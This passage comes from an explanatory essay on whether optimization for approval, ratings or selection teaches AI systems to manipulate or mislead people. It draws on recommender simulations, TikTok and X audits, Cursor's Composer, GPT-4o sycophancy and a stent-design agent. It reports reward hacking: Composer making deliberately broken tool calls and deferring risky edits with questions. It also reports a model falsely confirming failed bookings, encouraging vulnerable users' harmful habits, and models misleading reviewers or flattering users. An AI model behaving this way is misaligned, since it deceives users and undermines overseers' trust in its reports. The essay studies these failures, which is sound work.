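- It is revealed if the program would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough training and capacity. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The program pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

A recommender has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, because losing them could improve its accuracy. If training considers only the current prediction, the recommender shouldn't learn to act on that incentive. Whether it does depends on the training method, which a causal influence diagram doesn't show.

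Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive to change people is often better than rewarding a program for keeping them as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a program should pursue any incentive its training reveals. Both let the program give up some of its current score for a better score later. A program passes if it does not make this trade, as a myopic program should not.

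In the prediction test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the average penalty by about 0.25 in this round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A program that accounted for later rounds would therefore guess above 0.5 every time.

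The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the program plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the program did last time, defecting earns half a point more now, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Defecting is the right answer because it shows that the program doesn't account for future rounds.

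With ordinary training, programs passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each copy learns. This outer loop ranked copies only by their scores in the last round of each interval, so it was not explicitly designed to reward long-term results. Even so, programs often failed the tests, especially when there were many copies and the comparisons were frequent.

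In the prediction test, ordinary training improves each copy's score in the current round, which pushes its guesses toward zero. Selection, by contrast, compares copies that face different problems. A copy that happened to guess 0.6 last time now has an easier problem than the others, so it scores better. Population-based training then duplicates that copy, including its tendency to guess 0.6.

This explanation requires some time to pass between the bad guess and the comparison. But population-based training led to cooperation even when it compared the copies after every round, so Krueger and colleagues looked for a second cause. They tried Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. They set it to count only the immediate reward and used no outer loop, but it still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs.

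This happens because a program that usually repeats its last move rarely samples the whole table. Most of its experience of cooperating comes from the cell worth 0, and most of its experience of defecting comes from the cell worth −1/2. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting, although switching to defecting would always yield more in the current round. The result needed a special starting point, and without it the program always learned to defect. But a design program could make a similar mistake. If it nearly always adds a display to its heat pumps, it may credit the current display with sales that came from earlier displays changing buyers' expectations.

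### Moving programs between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. Normally, each copy of the program stays in its own copy of the simulated environment and benefits from whatever it did there earlier. With context swapping, the copies of the program switch environments after every round, so when one makes a sacrifice, the next one in that environment benefits.

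In the small tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of only 10 copies with selection after every round, where programs still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Short-term optimization did not remove the gain from changing people in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender showed a type of reader an article in the top position, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Readers who liked the top article also became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 copies of the recommender, with and without selecting for accuracy every ten rounds.

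Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and it increased the overall change in interests. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection was associated with more change above 60 percent accuracy and less change below it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong programs pick up the incentive that selection reveals. If so, testing a weak program could make an outer loop wrongly appear harmless.

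Context swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far the readers changed under selection. The groups of readers became less alike over time, so when a copy moved to a new group, the readers there needed different recommendations. Without selection, swapping mainly slowed learning.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a recommender that optimized for future clicks as well as immediate ones, counting a click one step later as 99.9 percent of a click now. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earned one point per click. They assumed that people who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own side.

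One user initially clicked on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3. Suppose it also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40 to 44 percent. The recommender then makes up the lost clicks after eight more left-wing recommendations, so showing the right-wing article early enough increases total clicks. A recommender that got credit only for the next click would never show it.

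The trained recommender behaved much as this calculation suggests. With the left-wing and right-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side they were on. It mostly showed them the opposing side in the second quarter, and mostly their own side after that. It didn't do this with the centrist user, whose opinions it couldn't shift. A much simpler rule, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had received the most clicks, got a similar score, so the recommender polarized its users for little or no extra reward.

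*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-term and long-term recommenders and also tested a penalty for changing users. Each item a user chooses gets three scores, based on the user's current preferences, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed from random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. A recommender maximizes only the score based on current preferences unless the penalty is added, in which case it maximizes all three with equal weight.

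| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender best satisfied the preferences users had at the time, partly by shifting nearly all users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their original preferences, their new choices had slightly negative value. The short-term recommender caused a smaller shift in the same direction.

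With the penalty, the long-term recommender did better than the short-term one because it could predict how users would change and avoid those changes. This suggests that planning ahead is dangerous mainly when the objective doesn't penalize changing people. But the penalty also lowered the score by current preferences, the closest measure to what a platform earns, by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28.

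A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them from people's choices. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this on simulated histories of ten choices each. A penalized recommender that learned entirely inside this model reached a true total of 15.52, almost as good as the 16.05 in the table. The model overestimated the total for the unpenalized long-term recommender, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked the recommenders correctly. A designer could use such a model to choose between recommenders, but should be careful about relying on its estimates of how much people will change.

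In all three studies, the researchers simulated users and gave them preferences that could change. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results show what different kinds of training can produce when people are this changeable, but finding out how changeable people really are requires evidence from real platforms.

### What people see on real platforms

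Researchers often audit a platform with automated accounts that imitate people with particular interests and record what the platform recommends. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports 323 such experiments in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos favoring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. In comparisons within the same state and week, Republican accounts received about 11.8 percent more videos that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more videos from the opposing side. Differences in likes, views and other measures of popularity did not explain the gap.

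A later study, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. It used 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, with a language model deciding which videos each account should watch. Some accounts began with a single controversial topic but also watched cooking videos when TikTok offered them. For accounts interested in climate change, vaccines or a flat earth, cooking videos gradually took over their feeds. The climate accounts received only six climate videos in total. For accounts interested in US politics, political videos stayed at 60 to 80 percent of the feed.

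Political accounts that watched only one side saw no drift toward either side. TikTok offered accounts that watched both sides mostly videos critical of right-wing politics, and the share of these videos grew slightly. This is the opposite of the Republican tilt in 2024, although Pecher and colleagues note that the news at the time may explain it. The two audits don't support the idea that TikTok always pushes people in one political direction, or always toward extremes.

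An automated account has fixed interests, so it is useful for measuring what a platform shows but can't be used to measure whether the videos would have changed anybody's mind.

### What people come to believe

In an experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to use one of two randomly assigned feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. One showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The other was X's algorithmic feed, which reorders posts and adds some from other accounts.

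About 1,200 of the participants used the chronological feed before the study. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, 41 percent of them had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33 percent of those who didn't switch. Their party loyalty and their feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

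Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because the algorithm had shown people more posts by conservative activists, and some had begun to follow those activists, so they kept seeing the posts after it was turned off. This could also explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. However, the two groups on X had chosen their original feeds themselves, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

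Immediate reactions are easier to find than lasting ones. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking left them feeling warmer toward their own political side and colder toward the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether such feelings last.

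These studies are good evidence that a feed can change what people think, but they don't show that the platform gains from the change. X's algorithm might favor conservative activists only because their posts attract clicks today, with the shift in opinion as a side effect. None of the experiments varied how far ahead the recommender optimized, so they can't show how much of the effect short-term optimization would remove.

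In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence about the gain. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some people kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives meant to reduce hostility or add reliable news. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

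If hostility between parties made users more valuable to a platform, reducing it should reduce the time they spend there. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but on X it rose by 0.32 minutes. This is weak support for the idea that platforms profit from polarizing people, and the result on X is evidence against it. The test is imperfect because the alternatives also changed which posts people saw, which directly affects how long they stay. The extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people chose to post. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce hostility more.

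### A company as the outer loop

Engineering companies also select among the programs they use. Suppose a heat pump maker has two design programs, each supplying its own region and credited only for the current year's sales. One of them always adds a display with an exaggerated "money saved" figure because of a quirk in its starting settings. The display raises the price and reduces the pump's market share by two percentage points that year. But people see the figure in their neighbors' homes and begin to overestimate what a heat pump saves, which adds five points to the maker's share in that region the following year.

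The program without a display wins 50 percent of its market every year. The one with a display wins 48 percent in the first year and 53 percent in each later year. In any single year, the second program would sell more without the display, so misleading buyers doesn't raise its own score. But if the company compares the two programs after three years and keeps the better seller, it keeps the one that misleads buyers and may then use it in every region.

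This is the prisoner's dilemma test with buyers added. In that test, selection caused more failures when there were many copies and frequent comparisons. A manufacturer with five design programs and a yearly review has neither, and its programs might drop the display on their own before the first review. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view that outer loops are usually weak. The problem could be serious for a company that ran thousands of language-model agents and compared their online sales every week.

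Such a company could rotate its programs between regions, so that none benefits from the beliefs it created. But regions differ in climate, housing and what people already believe about heat pumps, so rotation may fail as it did in the simulated recommender, where the groups of readers had diverged. It would be more dependable to select programs by something that buyers' opinions can't affect, such as their metered home electricity use. The company would still need sales figures to learn what people want, but it wouldn't use them to decide which program to keep.

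The experiment on X also suggests how to test whether a product has changed people. If the maker removed the display from a region that had used it for years, sales might stay the same because buyers still had inflated expectations, and the maker could wrongly conclude that the display had never mattered. The maker should instead introduce the display in randomly chosen regions and measure buyers' beliefs there and elsewhere before and after.

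Reviewers can change just as buyers can. Suppose a company keeps whichever program's power grid controllers pass review most often. One program's early designs contain small components that nobody can fully explain, all of which turn out to be harmless. The reviewers get used to such components and question them less. Each design gets credit only for its own approval, but the company still keeps the program that made its reviewers less careful. With only a few reviews a year, the outer loop would be slow. But reviewers of such systems rarely see a serious failure, so they would have few chances to notice that their standards had slipped.

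## What systems learn when acceptance is the reward

A program whose designs win more approvals may be doing better work, persuading its reviewers more effectively, or both. Experiments on news feeds can't separate these explanations, because there is no correct post to show. Engineers can often compare approval with a measured result, such as whether code passes its tests or how much electricity a heat pump uses.

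### A coding model that learns from its users

The case nearest to engineering design is Composer, a language model that writes and edits software in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company, also called Cursor, trains the model on users' responses. The editor records how users react to the model's work, for instance whether an edit stays in the code. The company turns these reactions into rewards, adjusts the model to earn more of them, tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

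Cursor also trains its models on simulated tasks, where the reward depends on whether the code is correct, succinct and well engineered (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Jackson and colleagues added feedback from real users because the person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer, a problem that also limits synthetic consumers. Training on live feedback is still unusual. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that most developers of coding agents who use feedback from users extract it from old logs.

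Cursor tested the result by giving some users the new version and others the old one. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often, and responses arrived 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, so the number of extra edits users kept is unknown. The first two figures also measure the kind of user reaction that the training rewards. A developer might keep an edit because it works, or because it looks right and nobody has tested it yet. Better code is probably the main explanation, since developers tend to run new code soon after they get it, but an independent count of bugs would be stronger evidence.

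### Two shortcuts that persuaded nobody

Jackson and colleagues also found two ways Composer avoided bad scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

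The second shortcut was to ask questions. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being kept then averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than asking a question. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but Composer also learned to ask to put off risky edits. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

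The broken calls required no model of people. Composer only had to recognize tasks it would probably fail, and it gained from the calls because of a rule about which data to keep. The evolved circuits that picked up radio signals similarly exploited a measurement without any knowledge of who had set it up. The questions required slightly more, an estimate of whether an edit would score well. That estimate could be a simple model of people, but an estimate of whether the code was correct would have worked almost as well. Neither shortcut depended on what users believed or overlooked, or gained anything from changing their minds. Cursor found similar oddities in simulated training, where Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments.

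Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work and complain when they can't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a good argument about faults that users notice quickly, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, though even in that case Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching the problem.

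The argument is much weaker for faults that appear after the reward is recorded. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a security flaw takes 30 days to be discovered, Cursor could release 144 more versions in the meantime, all trained on data that counts the flawed edit as a success. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but a reward recorded within an hour can't reflect problems that users discover a month later.

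### Users whose ratings reward manipulation

An earlier experiment shows what can happen when some users give high ratings to replies that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Training made well-rated replies more likely, and the process was then repeated with the updated model.

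In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. An engineering agent could face the same choice when a simulation crashes and the client sees only the final report.

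In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by harmful habits such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made some users gullible or dependent on the therapist, and these users rewarded the model for encouraging the habit, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage the habit in them and advise everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, and finding such rare behavior takes far more sampling than measuring an average.

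Unlike Composer's shortcuts, this behavior required information about people, because the model had to tell the two kinds of user apart. It did this using the background descriptions in each conversation, and the result held even when those descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. A design agent with access to customer profiles would have similar information.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns, which supports the earlier point that short-term optimization does not remove influence that works immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps. They saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable to show what a better long-term optimizer would do.

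Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The other remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to recognize as deception.

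No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable users so that manipulating them would be rewarded. The experiment therefore provides little information about how many real users give ratings that reward manipulation. But it is good evidence that if a small group does, a model can learn during training to identify that group and treat it differently, without anyone intending this.

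### Reviewers who approve wrong answers

Paid reviewers should be harder to fool than users, since their job is to find mistakes and the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes mistakes harder to find. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training then raises the predicted score. The reward model is a model of human judgment that the developers build on purpose.

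Wen and colleagues used two kinds of task with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. They had observed that reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

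| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent but passed all of the reviewer's tests.

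Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) undermine much of that conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model for the question task was never given the passage, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The model answering the questions was given only the beginning of each passage. In 86 to 88 percent of the training examples, that part didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer, so the model could learn to sound correct but could hardly learn to be correct.

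Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question experiments with the full passages, a newer model and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the new model and the smaller changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so cutting the passages was not enough by itself to reproduce the original result.

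According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the missing information as a realistic way to represent reviewers who lack time to read everything. Some design reviews are like that, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention the choice, and most developers would treat it as a bug. The corrected experiment did not repeat the human study, and nobody has corrected the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. The rates in the table therefore show how far approval can diverge from correctness when the model can't do the work and the judge can't check it, but they are poor estimates of what normal training does.

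Another experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this reading. When they rewarded correct answers instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### Selling the same product more successfully

A sales pitch is a purer test of persuasion, because the product stays the same and only its description changes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people commented on both and chose one. Training then reinforced the more popular version. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's thoughts, so it was explicitly learning to model its audience.

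A separate model, GPT-4o, looked for harmful content before and after training. These are its results for the text feedback method, as percentages of messages, with the relative change in brackets:

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 (+40%) | 2.28 → 2.60 (+14%) |
| Populist language in election messages | 26.69 → 29.87 (+12%) | 23.02 → 24.97 (+8%) |
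| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 → 7.23 (+27%) | 5.08 → 6.41 (+26%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 (+16%) | 0.98 → 1.37 (+40%) |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 (+189%) | 7.78 → 5.53 (−29%) |

Nine of the ten measures rose, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model claimed the case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. But some of the changes are smaller than the relative figures suggest. If each of the 1,024 products in the test got one pitch, Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. Among the same number of posts, Qwen's count of those with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which chance probably doesn't explain. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 percent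 gain in sales with the 14 percent rise in misrepresentation, but the first figure comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback.

Training Llama to predict customers' thoughts, a method called text feedback, made little difference to its sales. Its pitches beat those of the untrained model in 55.9 percent of comparisons with text feedback and 56.3 percent without it. This somewhat supports the view that the objective matters more than whether engineers add a human model. A language model already has a lot of information about customers, and training it on the more popular pitches was enough to make it use some of that information.

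El and Zou also tested the pitches on real people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This is clearly above the 50 percent expected by chance, so training on simulated customers did carry over to people. Lies can explain only a small part of the gain. If 2.6 percent of the pitches were misleading, and each won a comparison in which it would otherwise have had an even chance, they would account for 1.3 of the 6.2 percentage points above 50. The rest came from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. Some of these may have been clearer and more useful to buyers, and others may just have been more exciting, but we can't distinguish the two by counting false statements or sales.

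### When ratings overruled the experts

Companies also train chatbots on acceptance in products that millions of people use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of engagement. The team trained models to predict whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs up, and used the predictions to select training examples. Trained annotators supplied the main reward because the user signals were noisy. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4 percent on Meta's measure of engagement depth.

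The characters also got better at following instructions, so part of the gain was probably real improvement. But a week of engagement can't show whether people were glad they spent the time.

OpenAI found a gap between user ratings and quality after releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong.

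OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good ratings, much as an engineering firm might approve a design because customers liked it, despite its inspectors' concerns.

Wider use exposed the problem within two days, which somewhat supports Cursor's claim that real users catch what tests miss. But feedback from users had also helped cause the problem and justify the release. Many people can like each reply they get and still object once they see how the model behaves overall. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

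OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case is not a clean experiment. Later research also suggests that sycophancy often begins before any training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every training stage of models whose developers had published the whole process. It came mainly from training on ordinary text and example answers rather than on people's preferences. The evidence about ordinary text is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models trained only on text and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models of that kind. These results are compatible with OpenAI's account, because a reward for approval can strengthen a habit that it didn't create. Removing the reward may therefore leave the habit in place, including in a model that an engineering company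 buys for technical work.

### Conversations that people rate well and may regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm from ordinary use in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards, they mostly measured the potential for such harm. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort a person's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships.

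The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher than average share of thumbs up. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief without noticing. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that the harm had already affected users' value judgments or actions. Some users, for example, had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then came back to say "it wasn't me".

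This comparison is limited because the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. People who choose to give ratings may also differ from other users. Still, if users disliked these conversations at the time, the ratings should have shown it.

A company that trained directly on such ratings would risk rewarding the harmful conversations. Anthropic's own reward model, which it trains to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for disempowering answers, but it did not protect against them either. Sharma and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting the highest-scoring answers changed the share of disempowering ones very little.

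Many of these users could have checked what Claude told them, but they rarely did. They were usually looking for confirmation and often got it. An engineer who asks an agent whether a favorite design is sound might also look for confirmation instead of testing the answer.

### What decides between better work and better persuasion

These cases differ in how well people could check the work before they gave their verdict, and in how easily the system could do the work properly. A small model shows how the two interact. Suppose a design has a fault. The optimizer can try to repair it, and succeeds with probability *r*. Or it can hide the fault, and reviewers find a hidden fault with probability *d* before they give their rating. If they approve every design in which they see no fault, and always see a failed repair, then repairing wins approval with probability *r* and hiding wins it with probability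 1 − *d*. Hiding therefore scores better whenever:

*r* + *d* < 1

For a routine piece of code, *r* might be 0.8 and *d* 0.6. Repair gets approval 80 percent of the time and hiding 40 percent, so training on approval improves the code. For an unfamiliar power grid controller, *r* might be 0.3 and *d* 0.2. Repair gets approval 30 percent of the time and hiding 80 percent, so the same training would teach the optimizer to hide faults. These numbers are invented, but the comparison helps explain why the two versions of the question experiment had such different results. Without the passages, the model being trained could do little to improve its answers, and the judge could hardly detect a wrong one. Supplying the passages raised both *r* and *d*, and training then produced better answers.

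The timing of the reward matters because *d* includes only the faults people find before the optimizer receives it. Heat pump owners hear a noisy fan on the first night, but they may not learn the running cost until the end of winter. A manufacturer that trained its design agent on reviews from the first week would probably get quieter pumps. If the agent also wrote the sales material, it might learn to make running costs sound lower than they are. Both changes would raise the ratings, so a single acceptance signal can improve one part of a product while rewarding persuasion about another.

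Waiting for the winter bills would solve much of this problem, but each round of training would then take a year instead of five hours. A manufacturer could compromise by using quick ratings for noise and ease of use, and metered electricity for efficiency. It could also have experts examine a random sample of designs without a time limit, then give their findings much more weight than the ratings.

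Coding agents may soon face a similar delay. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks and receive feedback less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. It may be clearer about whether a program runs at all, but a complete program has more places for a fault than a single edit, and a user who returns after several hours may examine each part less carefully.

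## Do purely technical tasks keep people out of the optimizer's reasoning?

An engineer can try to keep people out of an optimizer's problem by choosing a task with a physical objective and scoring it with a program instead of human ratings. Kumar and Garrabrant's case for avoiding human models depends on this approach working. The opposing view is that a capable model will consider who grades its work, and how, even when it is designing a metal part. The best evidence so far comes from one engineering project and two studies of what language models learn during training.

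### A stent without customers

The stent redesign by Starostina and colleagues is about as technical as a design task can be. A stent is a small metal tube, cut into rings of zigzag struts, that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. When a balloon expands this one, the struts bend at its 60 zigzag corners, called crowns, and the strain there largely determines whether the metal fails. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to lower the 90th percentile of the crown strains, a level that only the six most strained crowns exceed. Within small tolerances, the expanded stent also had to be as wide as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal.

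The agent could change about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD model. With 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design, it lowered the objective by 32 percent. Given the same number of simulations, Tosca, a commercial shape optimizer, lowered the objective by 10 percent and then lost part of that gain. Tosca was minimizing a different quantity, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move. It lowered that stress by 39 percent while strain built up in the parts it could not change. Starostina and colleagues think an expert might have achieved a better result with Tosca by setting it up differently.

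They also tested whether the agent used the simulation results or relied on what it already knew about stents. They restarted the agent four times from the end of the first round, twice with the real results and twice with results they had shuffled between similar crowns. The shuffled results looked plausible but showed the highest strains in the wrong places. The agent had to predict the three most strained crowns in each new design, making 18 predictions with each version of the results. With the real results, 12 of the 18 were among the five worst crowns. With the shuffled results, only one was, while 14 were among the five that looked worst in the false data. Random guesses would have hit either group about 1.5 times.

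The agent's design changes followed the false data less closely than its predictions did. When the researchers repeated the test just before the agent's best design, both continuations with real results adjusted the crowns that were truly most strained, and neither continuation with shuffled results did. But with shuffled results, the agent changed settings shared by the whole stent rather than moving its main reinforcement to the crowns that looked worst in the false data, and the test can't show why.

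The results are good evidence that the agent used the physics, although there were only two continuations of each kind. We can't tell from them whether it also thought about its graders, because an agent that did both could have made the same predictions.

### What the agent knew about its judge

GPT-6 Astra had little need to guess how its designs would score, because its instructions stated the objective, every limit and the score of the design it had to beat, and a fixed script applied them. The agent also had to give reasons for each design and write a final summary, so it could expect someone to read its explanations. Starostina and colleagues do not report searching its messages for reasoning about graders or readers, so the lack of reported examples is not evidence that the agent never thought about them.

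Some details suggest that agents in this project took their judges into account. In a smaller problem, a plate with a hole, some agents could simulate their designs only on a coarse mesh but knew that a finer mesh would decide their score. One of them explicitly corrected for the difference. This was reasoning about a grader, and it was also sound engineering, because a finer mesh gives a more accurate stress. In its final summary of the stent, GPT-6 Astra correctly warned that its results "are not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation". The scoring script did not use this warning, so the agent probably wrote it for human readers.

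The project also produced shortcuts that required no knowledge of people. In early trials, the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra for a design in a single reply, and in two of the three replies where it had been told the part was a stent, it made the stent longer. Losing 1.33 millimeters shortens a 38.7-millimeter stent by 3.4 percent but a 41-millimeter stent by 3.2 percent. A longer stent would therefore have met a percentage limit more easily, so the researchers set the limit in millimeters.

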